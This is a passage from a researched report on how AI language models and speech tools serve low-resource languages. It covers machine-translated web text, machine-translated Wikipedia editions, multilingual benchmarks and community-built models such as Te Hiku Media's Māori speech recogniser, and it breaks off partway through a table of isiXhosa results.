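Some of the text that developers collect in small languages did not come from speakers. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that a lot of web text exists in many languages, and that the more languages a sentence appears in, the worse the translations are, which suggests that machines produced them. Such text makes up much of what is online in lower-resource languages that translation software supports. It is shorter and more predictable than other web text, and a limited investigation suggested that much of it began as low-quality English pages, translated in bulk to earn advertising money. A model that learns a language from these pages will learn little about the speakers' own affairs.

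Developers want to remove bad translations but often cannot recognise them. According to *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026), the quality of translation into low-resource languages varies so much between systems and subjects that a detector trained on one kind of text often fails on another.

Machine translation can also help if the originals and the translations are good enough. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a training corpus of a trillion tokens, made by translating English documents into 36 languages. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* cites studies of Arabic and Indian languages in which models pretrained on translated text did as well as those pretrained on native text, although it was unclear whether this would hold for larger models. Such translation gives a model more training text in a language but no new facts about the places where people speak it, so it would do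 little for the Nepali applicant.

### The Wikipedia feedback loop

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and developers value it because its text is free and usually clean. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a September 2025 article by Jacob Judah in MIT Technology Review, describes how machine translation can make the smaller editions unreliable. People who do not speak a small language use translation software to add articles to its edition, often with good intentions, and the edition has too few fluent editors to correct the mistakes. Developers then train models on these articles, the models learn the mistakes, and people use those models to write more articles.

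Wikipedia supplies much of the training text for some languages. Judah cites a 2020 estimate that it provided more than half of the training data for models translating Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona, and a 2022 study that found it was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages. Volunteers who edit Wikipedia in four African languages told Judah that, by their informal estimate, between 40 and 60 per cent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. MIT Technology Review also examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

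Judah gives examples of errors in Fulfulde, a language of farmers and herders across the Sahel. Google Translate translated the Fulfulde word for January as June, and ChatGPT translated it as August or September. One young Nigerian spends three hours a day correcting Fulfulde articles and cannot keep up.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested whether bad articles make worse models in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*. They ran every non-English edition of Wikipedia through a filter designed for messy web text, which removed much of the material. The discarded text included articles in the wrong language or script, templates repeated with a few words changed, and a great deal of bot-written text. Models trained on the remaining text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on the full text, and the gains were largest for the lowest-quality editions.

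The Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia has more articles than the Standard Arabic one, largely because users translated English pages with templates and didn't check the results. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on bot-written or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on human writing.

Both findings support the step from poor articles to poorer models. Nobody has traced the full loop and shown that a new generation of software writes a small language worse than the previous one. Burkert and colleagues found that translation to and from low-resource languages improved with successive releases up to mid-2026. However, they chose only languages with a settled standard variety and some official authority over it, and they did not include Greenlandic, Inuktitut or Fulfulde. The loop has not stopped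 progress in general, but it may still hold back languages for which Wikipedia is nearly the only source of text.

### Greenlandic, Inari Saami and Welsh

Greenlandic is the best-known example of a language harmed this way. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language in Copenhagen, took over its Wikipedia, it had about 1,500 articles, almost all written by people who did not speak Greenlandic. According to Judah, one article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition and eventually asked Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, to close it.

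On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted the proposal *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, mainly because the site lacked a community. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. The committee also said that machine-generated articles, at first from experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". It also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Greenlanders did not lose their main forum, because their parliament and public broadcaster use the language. The greater danger was that outsiders' software would be trained on Greenlandic text produced by people who could not speak the language.

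Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers but a healthier Wikipedia than Greenlandic does. Judah reports that it holds more than 6,000 articles and that a fluent speaker checks each one. The association behind it is trying to revive the language, and uses the encyclopaedia in schools and to spread new words. Unlike the Greenlandic one, it began with people who wanted to write in their own language for one another.

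Welsh editors have used AI to add articles. In *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*, an account of work at the National Library of Wales, Evans (2026) reports that Welsh Wikipedia had 29 active editors in a month when the English edition had nearly 39,000. Evans set out, with government money, to add 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music. Dates, birthplaces and lists of films came from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, to give ChatGPT fewer chances to make mistakes. ChatGPT wrote only a summary of 100 to 150 words, based on the English article. Its Welsh was sometimes poor when it summarised and translated in one step, but improved greatly when Evans told it to summarise first and then translate.

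Evans then proofread every summary. Almost all needed small corrections, mostly where the Welsh followed the English too literally or was correct but awkward. For example, ChatGPT frequently called silent films "ffilmau tawel", or quiet films. There were very few factual errors and no invented facts. Before publishing the main batch, Evans posted samples, corrected further mistakes that other editors found, and got their agreement. The whole process took a fraction of the time needed to write the articles from scratch. This is Evans's own assessment of the project. ChatGPT already wrote passable Welsh and the Welsh government pays for such work, but a Fulfulde volunteer has neither advantage.

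Fluent people who will check the text therefore seem to matter more than a large number of speakers, since Greenlandic has over a hundred times as many speakers as Inari Saami. The committee moved what was left of the Greenlandic edition to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps editions that are not yet ready. Editions can leave the Incubator, as the one in Nawat, an indigenous language of El Salvador, did after 16 years, many of them dormant. Volunteers recruited and trained new contributors, and Wikimedia recognised it as a full Wikipedia in January 2026, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026).

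## Measuring the gap between languages, 2020 to 2026

A fluent speaker can tell within minutes that a chatbot writes poor Fulfulde, but that impression does not show whether the chatbot is worse at Fulfulde than at Welsh, or better than it was last year. To make such comparisons, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that they give to many models. A multilingual benchmark should be about equally hard in every language, because otherwise a lower score may only mean a harder test. Equal difficulty has been hard to achieve, and researchers have changed their methods several times since 2020.

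### Translated exams

The cheapest way to measure the gap is to translate an English exam. Two popular choices were MMLU, a 2020 collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and MGSM, a 2022 set of 250 maths word problems that translators put into ten other languages, including Swahili and Telugu. If a model solves 90 per cent of the problems in English and 75 per cent in Swahili, the apparent gap is 15 percentage points.

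Translation can make this gap look larger or smaller than it is. If the translator gets a number wrong, the expected answer no longer fits the question, and the model loses marks for the translator's mistake. A Swahili translation that follows the English too closely may be easier for the model than ordinary Swahili, because the model has seen much more English. The subject matter can also mislead. MMLU includes questions on American law, and answering them correctly in Nepali shows knowledge that few Nepalis need.

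In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) initially found the usual gap on MGSM, even for high-resource languages. They then found several translation errors in the problems and noticed that researchers had no standard way of picking the final answer out of a model's reply. A program that looks for "1,250", for instance, might reject "1.250", the German way of writing the same number. When the team dealt with both issues, the gap mostly disappeared. In *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) put the remaining difference between English and Telugu at 1.2 per cent for one Google model.

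Translation errors are most common among the test results that look most like a language gap. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Faulty translation affected at most 6.4 per cent of its dataset, but it explained up to 59 per cent of the failures on tasks that an agent completed in English and never completed in the other language.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that even a perfectly translated exam may mostly measure something other than language. They ranked six versions of three models by their scores on a translated maths competition. The ranking was almost the same as on an English maths competition, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, but it had no relation to the ratings that users gave the models' answers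 in seven languages. When one model got problems wrong in French, Russian or Thai, the cause was always its reasoning, not a misreading of the question. But six versions are very few for a correlation, and all seven languages with user ratings have plenty of data. A model is much more likely to misread a question in Quechua than in French.

Skorobogat and colleagues make a similar complaint about INCLUDE, a benchmark built from local exams rather than translations. Most errors on it came from missing facts, which they do not count as a language failure. But a model that lacks a local fact leaves a voter as uninformed as one that misreads the question.

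### FLORES, Belebele and Sahara

To build FLORES, a translation benchmark, Meta's researchers took about 3,000 sentences from English websites run by Wikimedia and paid professionals to translate them. The 2022 edition covers about 200 languages. Researchers have a model translate the same sentences and compare its output with the human version, usually by counting shared words or letters. This is a cheap way to compare many languages, but a good translation scores lower if its wording differs from the human version.

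Belebele, which Meta published in 2023, adds 900 multiple-choice questions to passages from FLORES, in 122 language varieties. Because every model reads the same passages and answers the same questions, Belebele gives a fairer comparison than separate exams in each language. But a model can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing among the four options, and the benchmark does not test writing. Both benchmarks are public, so later models may have seen the answers in training. Since all the passages were originally written in English, neither benchmark shows whether a model can understand a Tamil newspaper or a Swahili forum.

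Other researchers have built tests from material originally written in each language. INCLUDE covers 44 languages, and MultiLoKo tests local knowledge in 31. These tests are closer to what people want to know, but they make languages harder to compare again. If the German questions come from a driving test and the French ones from a history exam, a difference in scores is little evidence that a model handles one language better than the other.

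Sahara, which researchers at the University of British Columbia assembled from existing datasets and released in 2025, covers 517 African languages, far more than any of these. It covers so many largely because one of its tasks is to identify which language a text is in. Far fewer of the 517 have data for harder tasks, such as answering questions. The breadth is still useful because it shows where tests are missing as well as where models fail.

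### Changing only the language of the passage

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tried to isolate the effect of language by keeping everything else the same. They needed texts that people had translated carefully into languages from several resource classes, and found them in the publications of Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish in more than 1,000 languages. As in the days of the mission presses, a religious publisher had produced text in languages that commercial publishers ignored.

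Five models from different companies read 150 articles in each of 18 languages. Only the language of the article changed. The question, the correct answer and the model's reply were always in English, so a model's score did not depend on how well it wrote in, for example, Fon, a language of Benin. Da Silva and Eicher scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct answer, and based their main result on questions that required some inference.

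The models scored an average of 0.456 when they read the article in English and 0.078 lower, or about 17 per cent, when they read it in one of 16 other languages. They also scored 0.061 lower when they read it in Portuguese, which has plenty of training text. The average loss across the 16 languages was only 0.016 larger than the loss for Portuguese.

Part of the Portuguese loss probably comes from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can copy its words, while one that reads the Portuguese article has to translate them and may choose synonyms, which score nothing. The loss was largest for questions whose answers a model could copy or piece together from the text, and smaller for questions about the article's purpose. The figure of 0.016 excludes most of this effect, so it is a better estimate of what speakers of low-resource languages lose compared with speakers of Portuguese.

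The small average conceals very large losses in a few languages, as a side experiment showed. da Silva and Eicher put 36 of the questions to four of the models without any article. The models still scored 0.285, because they could guess or already knew the answer. The benefit of reading is therefore only what the article adds to that score:

| Language of the article | Resource class | Loss compared with English | What reading added to the score |
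|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | none | 0.147 |
| Portuguese | 4 | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| Swahili | 2 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Fon | 0 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Aymara | 1 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | unclassified | 0.120 | 0.016 |

Giving the models the article in Fon barely helped, while giving it in Swahili helped about as much as giving it in Portuguese. The figures in the last column are rough because they are based on only 36 questions, but the bottom three languages also did worst when da Silva and Eicher repeated the main experiment with FLORES passages.

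Human readers also preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language in 61.6 per cent of 138 clear choices between two answers from the same model. They often disagreed, however, when they rated single answers.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest in English but was not the best model across languages. It had the largest loss, 0.101, compared with 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A buyer who chooses a chatbot for a ministry in Benin by its English results could easily choose the wrong one.

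### Translating out of English and back

Da Silva and Eicher's experiment tested only reading. To test writing as well, researchers have returned to an old method, round-trip translation. A model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English versions. This requires no human translators, and the judge does not need to know the other language.

Burkert and colleagues used this method for M-GATE, the 30-language benchmark described in the last section. Three language models from different companies rated each result from 1 (the meaning is lost) to 5 (the meaning is intact). Three professional linguists scored 300 of the results for comparison, and the linguists' average ratings agreed well with the models' in both high- and low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and reported results for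 the 50 hardest sentences.

Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, which is close to full preservation. Fijian scored 0.29, Quechua 0.30 and Guarani, an official language of Paraguay, 0.31, so most of the meaning was lost. Everyday sentences would score higher than the test sentences, but a politician's speech or a letter of complaint may be just as difficult. One test sentence implies that a man is a liar by saying that his figures do not match the documents. A translation that kept the mismatch but lost the implication scored only 3 out of 5.

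The most common serious error was losing track of who did what. When a passage mentioned two women or two men, a sentence like "she dismissed his concerns" could become "the concerns were dismissed". This happened in languages of every resource level. In a news report about a minister or a complaint about an official, the name of the person responsible is usually the main point.

Skorobogat and colleagues made the test harder in their own benchmark, LiT, by translating 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. One African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and a South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. A single language model scored the results, taking off 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Texts with 80 points or more passed.

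On the two low-resource chains, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 75.4 points, compared with 91.0 on the high-resource chains. The next best model averaged 43.7 on the low-resource chains. The share of texts that passed shows the same drop:

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
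| Qwen 3.5 397B | 89.5% | 82.0% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5 | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 56.0% | 7.2% |

Errors accumulate along a chain, so a model that is strong in three languages can still fail because it is weak in a fourth. Gemma passed 60 per cent of texts on the African chain but 4 per cent on the South American one, probably because of Quechua and Guarani. The table also exaggerates the distance between Google and everyone else, because nearly all the other models tested have weights that anyone can download. Skorobogat and colleagues did not test the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

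Models did worst on informal writing. On average, they passed 31 per cent of texts with slang or casual phrasing, compared with 53 per cent of all texts. Citizens often write this way to councillors or in forums.

Critics have long pointed out that round-trip translation can hide mistakes. A program that left difficult English words untranslated would recover them perfectly on the way back, although a Fijian reader could not have understood them. Skorobogat and colleagues tested 60 sentences that should cause such trouble, including idioms and ambiguous words, and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main test. This suggests that the method compares models fairly, but it does not show that the intermediate Fijian reads well, which only a Fijian speaker can judge.

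### Fluent answers that are wrong

Kazakh has about 19 million speakers and Mongolian about 6 million. For *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) wrote 50 questions on facts, reasoning, technical terms and local culture, and put them to eight models in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Another language model graded each answer for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The models averaged 90.7 per cent in English, 76.9 in Kazakh and 74.0 in Mongolian.

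More than half of this gap came from Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for wide language coverage. It scored 82.3 per cent in English, 15.7 in Kazakh and 4.7 in Mongolian, and often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language. The other seven models scored on average about 6 points lower in Kazakh than in English, and 8 points lower in Mongolian.

Beibitkhan's more worrying finding is that models write well while getting facts wrong, which he calls the fluency illusion. The published averages imply that the seven models other than Aya scored at least 98 per cent for fluency in Mongolian but only about 70 per cent for accuracy, so the style of an answer gives a Mongolian reader few clues about whether to trust it. The effect looks weaker in the averages for all eight models, where fluency fell almost as much as accuracy (11 points against 13 in Kazakh), because Aya's wrong-language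 answers pulled the fluency average down.

English answers also contained errors, with an average accuracy of 78.5 per cent, but English readers can check them against far more sources. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used 50 questions and an automatic grader that may have misread Kazakh and Mongolian.

For M-GATE's grammar test, linguists wrote 100 sentences in each language, half of them with a grammatical error that has no English equivalent, such as the wrong Khmer counting word for clothes. They kept sentences that had fooled at least two of five models. On these, 29 of 53 models did no better than chance, and the models missed more than half of the errors. The models did much better on ordinary mistakes, but they tend to accept text that a careful native speaker would correct, so volunteers who clean up small Wikipedias cannot rely on them to proofread.

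### Long tasks in large languages

Even speakers of widely spoken languages get worse results when a task is long enough. Jain and colleagues wrote five logic puzzles that can be extended to any length using a few template sentences, and had native speakers check the templates in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. In one puzzle the model follows a list of keys from room to room and names the last room. People and places have codes such as A1234 instead of names, so that spelling cannot affect the result.

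In every language, all four models solved short puzzles easily and failed at very long ones. On puzzles of intermediate length, accuracy fell sooner in most of the other languages than in English. On the room puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash was up to 53 percentage points less accurate in Hindi than in English, 45 in Telugu and 28 in Chinese. On another puzzle, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, was up to 25 points more accurate in Chinese than in English.

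These are worst cases on artificial problems, and on several puzzles there was no clear gap. Still, they show why a test of short questions can miss an important difference. A Hindi speaker may get as good an answer as an English speaker when asking for one fact, but a worse one when giving the same model a long file of council papers.

### Speech recognition

Many people speak a language that they do not read or write, so they can use a chatbot only if it recognises their speech well enough. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because added words count as errors.

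When OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022, it published error rates on FLEURS, a set of recordings of people reading FLORES sentences aloud. The largest version got about 4 per cent of words wrong in English and about 40 per cent in Swahili. In Amharic and Burmese the error rate was over 100 per cent, meaning more errors than words spoken, so the transcripts were useless.

In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported a character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, below 10 per cent for 78 per cent of them. That is a large improvement on Whisper, but a low character error rate can still leave many words wrong. If one letter in ten is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, nearly half of all six-letter words contain a mistake. In practice errors tend to cluster, so fewer words are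 affected. People reading prepared sentences are also easier to transcribe than a caller on a bad line or villagers talking over one another at a meeting.

Both measures assume that each word has one correct spelling. If a Karanga speaker of Shona says *fuma* and a program writes it that way, both measures count an error because the standard spelling is *pfuma*. Where no standard spelling exists, two careful transcribers may spell the same word differently, and the error rate then partly measures their disagreement.

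### Languages without a settled standard

Burkert and colleagues included a language in M-GATE only if it had one widely accepted standard variety, a settled spelling, and an authority, such as an academy or government body, that sets its grammar rules. The language also had to have few dialects, and its written and spoken forms had to be reasonably close. A grammar test needs settled rules because a question on which educated speakers disagree has no right answer.

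Kurdish dropped out of a benchmark in 2026, although some 30 million people speak it, because its speakers never had a government or church to settle its spelling. It has two main written forms: Kurmanji, which most Kurds in Turkey and Syria speak and usually write in Latin letters, and Sorani, which Kurds in Iraq and Iran write in a form of the Arabic script. No single authority covers both. The states that divided the Kurdish lands after the First World War had no interest in creating one, and Turkey suppressed publishing in Kurdish for much of the twentieth century.

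The exclusion was avoidable for half of the test, because the judges of the round trip see only English and could have scored Kurmanji and Sorani separately without deciding which is correct. FLORES already treats them as two languages. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that their rules favour languages with institutional support and that the choice is politically sensitive in some cases.

A language's passing score can also hide poor results for people who speak its other varieties. M-GATE tests Arabic in its modern standard form, which is nobody's mother tongue, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model reads a message in Maghrebi Arabic. It tests Quechua only in the Cusco variety, which fewer than a million people speak. Under a similar test in Zimbabwe, Doke's standard Shona would have qualified, but Ndau, long classed as a Shona dialect, almost certainly would not have.

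Other benchmarks leave out languages for different reasons. The benchmark by da Silva and Eicher could include only languages into which Jehovah's Witnesses had translated their own articles, and Fon is the only one from class 0, to which most languages belong. These omissions matter because developers use benchmarks to decide what to work on. If no test covers a language, a model can get worse at it without its developers noticing.

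### Is the gap closing?

The gap in translation quality is closing for languages that have a settled standard and at least some text. Burkert and colleagues compared 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Along the trend from the oldest to the newest, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for ten low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for ten high-resource languages, which narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models scored about 0.74 in the low-resource languages, which means minor losses of meaning on the judges' scale. The oldest models' translations had major losses.

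The gap narrowed partly because high-resource languages had little room left to improve. Few of the models date from before 2025, so the starting point is uncertain. But the rise from 0.33 to 0.51 is an improvement for people who use low-resource languages, regardless of how English scores change. Companies have released stronger models since September 2026, so the current figures are probably higher.

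The gains are uneven even among languages with almost no presence on the web. Maltese has about half a million speakers and 0.003 per cent of Common Crawl pages, yet it scored 0.74 on average across all models, old and new, far above Quechua, Guarani and Fijian. The European Union translates its laws into Maltese, one of its official languages, which gives developers good parallel text. Swahili has also nearly caught up, at least on reading tasks. Speakers of Fon, Aymara and Quechua have gained much less, and models still fail at basic reading comprehension in their languages.

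How much people benefit also depends on which model they can use. In M-GATE, models that cost more to run generally translated better, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between cost and quality. Gemini 3 Flash translated well despite being one of Google's cheaper models. But the models that anyone can download, which language communities usually use to build their own, were far behind it on the low-resource chains in LiT.

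## Models built by language communities, and who owns them, 2018 to 2026

Speakers of a language that AI models handle badly can wait for Google or OpenAI to improve, or they can build a model themselves. Since about 2018 some groups have built their own, usually with little money. Whoever builds a language tool decides which dialect it accepts, who may use the recordings behind it and when it is good enough to release. Missionaries made similar decisions about print in Africa, and most of the people affected had no say in them.

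### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitāia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. Five local tribes own it. It broadcasts in Māori, a Polynesian language that declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950, when the authorities were pushing English. Just over 200,000 New Zealanders can now hold a conversation in Māori.

The station taped its programmes and many local meetings, including interviews with elders who had grown up speaking Māori. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's account of its own history, describes a meeting in May 2013 as the turning point, when elders backed a move from radio into digital media. Staff digitised thousands of hours of tape, but transcribing it by hand was laborious. In 2018 they won government money to teach computers to transcribe it.

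A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts, and Māori had no large collection of these. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. It soon needed far more speech, including from children and learners, so it ran a public campaign. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The campaign produced over 300 hours of labelled speech, or about seven minutes per person. In their talk *Indigenous ASR* (2020), Te Hiku leaders Mahelona and Jones attributed the result to community and trust. Many of the readers' families had listened to Māori radio for decades, an advantage that an outside company collecting recordings would lack.

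*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's training data later grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, while the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The engineers also switched to a newer type of model, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. They measured the error rate on Te Hiku's own test sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the figures that OpenAI and Meta publish.

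The same team once held back a new version even though it had a lower error rate than the old one. The old version tended to drop a second speaker's words in interviews. The engineers trained the new one on recordings of different people joined together, which helped, but Te Hiku's language specialists found new mistakes when they read the test transcripts. People in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, although the spelling keeps the *wh*. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes spelled words as they were pronounced and split them, turning *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless *haka mua*.

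It had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense. The specialists would have accepted that error temporarily, because either word gave a grammatical sentence. But they refused to release a model that garbled the speech of the tribes that owned it. The team suspected that 930 additional hours of English had taught the model to write every *h* sound as the letter *h*. Adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country and over 500 hours of artificially mixed speech solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. A developer who looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty version. This is a single case, described by the people who made the decision, but it shows how control by speakers can change a product.

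Te Hiku Media's work has needed steady public money. The New Zealand government awarded its main grant, of NZ$13 million, in 2019 (Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). The grant covers seven years from 2020, according to RNZ, the national radio broadcaster, so it averages about NZ$1.9 million a year and is due to run out around 2027. Eleven people worked on the data science project in 2024, nine of them Indigenous.

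About 20 Māori stations now share their programmes through an app that Te Hiku built, and anyone can use its transcription service online. The stations already had an audience before speech recognition made decades of their recordings searchable. According to MBIE, the ministry that funds the project, Te Hiku has also proposed a tool to analyse material in Māori and English for people drawing up climate policy. That would come closer to influencing decisions than transcribing old interviews does.

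### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. Under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, Te Hiku decides on requests for data and tools according to Māori custom, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. The terms for its speech software forbid customers to use it for surveillance, tracking people or building their own collections of Māori language data.

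Ownership would be an awkward idea for such an archive because some of the native speakers on the tapes were born in the late nineteenth century and could not have agreed to the training of a language model. A guardian can decide for the dead and their descendants, provided the descendants accept the guardian. Te Hiku also kept the archive off YouTube and Facebook because a platform's terms may let the company make new products from whatever users upload.

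Te Hiku refuses to publish its data openly because large companies have the resources to benefit from open data and most Māori do not. It argues that by publishing openly, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were making Māori tools without proficient speakers. Other Māori experts warned in June 2026 that AI could become a new form of digital colonisation without stronger protections, Husband (2026) reported for a Māori radio station in *Digital Colonisation 2.0*.

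A New Zealand government lab made the Kaitiakitanga Licence its default for cultural material, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, and the Māori data specialist Taiuru has proposed five further licences based on it. But a licence binds only those who need the licensor's permission. OpenAI's published list of training data for its speech recogniser Whisper includes about 1,400 hours of audio labelled as Māori, which the company collected from the web. Te Hiku can withhold its best recordings, but it cannot stop others from training a worse recogniser on the Māori speech available online.

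### Masakhane

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as a loose group of African researchers. Africa has some 2,000 languages, but hardly any research on language technology dealt with them. The group organised itself online, where members share code, hold regular calls and welcome people without a university post. Someone who speaks Fon or Luganda can translate sentences, check other people's labels or train a small model with free computing, and is often credited as an author. By April 2026 the network had more than 2,000 researchers, according to Olofsson.

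In 2020 Masakhane members published translation tests for more than 30 African languages. They had trained most of their first models on Jehovah's Witnesses publications that other researchers had copied from the web. The publisher's terms prohibited such copying, and the publisher refused Masakhane's request for permission, so the network began making datasets it had the right to use. Native speakers labelled people, places and organisations in news stories in 20 languages (MasakhaNER 2.0), sorted news articles by topic in 16 (MasakhaNEWS) and translated news into other languages.

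These datasets are small. For isiXhosa, MasakhaNER 2.0 has 5,718 training sentences and MasakhaNEWS has 1,032 training articles. But researchers across Africa now train and test models on them, which they can do because Masakhane lets anyone download them.

For years much of the work was unpaid. Grants from the Lacuna Fund, which philanthropies and governments set up to pay for missing datasets, covered some of the labelling. In July 2025 Google's charitable arm announced $3 million for a Masakhane hub meant to produce open data and tools for more than 40 African languages. Anyone, including Google, will be free to train models on the results.

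### How a community builds a model

Projects differ widely in how they handle consent. Te Hiku asked readers to contribute under its licence. Karya, an Indian nonprofit, pays people about $5 an hour to record speech and shares some of the proceeds when it resells the data. Researchers who use text from the web usually don't ask for consent. The University of Cape Town team behind MzansiLM, a model for South Africa's languages, used only public collections and gave this as the main ethical safeguard.

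AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, recorded 7,348 hours of speech from about 16,000 people in the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, a list that omits Bhojpuri. When it released the collection in 2024, it had transcribed only 1,639 of those hours, because transcription takes far longer than recording. AI4Bharat also supplies models to Bhashini, the Indian government's translation and speech platform, which has asked citizens to donate recordings and translations since 2022.

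In Uganda, where people speak about 40 languages, most of the useful text was offline. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, scanned out-of-print books and transcribed radio programmes. Professional translators added Rutooro, Runyoro and Swahili to its set of 25,000 sentences. Sunbird AI also used Bible translations in 28 languages, some of them archaic, because a missionary translation can still be one of the longest texts a language has.

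Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026), in *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, relied on web collections and filtered them heavily, keeping only 3.5 per cent of the words from one source of translated web text. Their final corpus of 3.8 billion training tokens covers all eleven official written languages of South Africa, but 65 per cent of it is Afrikaans and 19 per cent English. isiNdebele, which has a million speakers, supplied about 819,000 tokens. The team capped Afrikaans and English to balance the mixture, but the model then did worse on later tasks, so they restored the original proportions.

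Builders also have to choose a dialect and a spelling, as Crowther and Doke did. They have more freedom with speech models than the missions had with a printing press. Te Hiku keeps one spelling and accepts several pronunciations. For spoken output, each dialect can have its own voice. Peter Keegan of the University of Auckland and the engineer Kingsley Eng made a synthetic voice that speaks a tribal dialect from less than eight hours of good recordings, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. Developers usually expect to need hundreds of hours. The software can run on one machine without an internet connection. Keegan hopes that every tribe will be able to provide its own voice, according to 1News' *'What is real?* (2025).

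Communities then train a model from scratch or start from one that someone else has already trained. Lelapa AI, a South African company, led the training of InkubaLM from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens in five African languages, English and French (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024). Meta used about 6,000 times as much text for Llama 3. Training InkubaLM took eight graphics chips 16 days, or roughly 3,100 chip-hours. That would cost $6,000 to $12,000 at $2 to $4 an hour, a typical rental price in 2024, though Microsoft donated the computing. Training MzansiLM took four chips 27 hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars at the same prices. Neither estimate includes salaries, failed runs or the years that volunteers spent on the data.

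Adapting an open model gives a community much more for its money, because the model has already learned general facts, such as what a passport is, and how to follow instructions. Sunbird AI made Sunflower by training Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, further on Ugandan text and then on pairs of good and bad answers. One pair taught it that the king of Buganda is the Kabaka, not the Mwami, and others trained it against repeating the same word over and over, a common failure in languages with little data. But the community inherits Alibaba's tokeniser and whatever views the base model picked up in training, and it depends on the company to keep releasing new models.

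Finally, speakers test the result. At Te Hiku, two or three language specialists and three or four engineers read each test report separately, then meet to discuss it. Akera and colleagues argue that speakers of the languages find failures faster than contractors hired from abroad. This step is cheap compared with the others, but it requires fluent speakers who can stay with a project for years.

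### Where small models win and lose

Lombard and colleagues compared MzansiLM with larger open models on the same tests. In isiXhosa the results were as follows, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Sorting news by topic | Finding names in text | Reading comprehension | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MzansiLM, best version for each test | 0.125 | 78.5 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 2.4 |
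| InkubaLM | 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 23.1 | 9.2 |
| AfroXLMR-large | 0.55 | 97.3 | 89.9 | – | – |
| AfroLlama | 8 | 50.2 | 5.6 | 24.8 | 0.0 |
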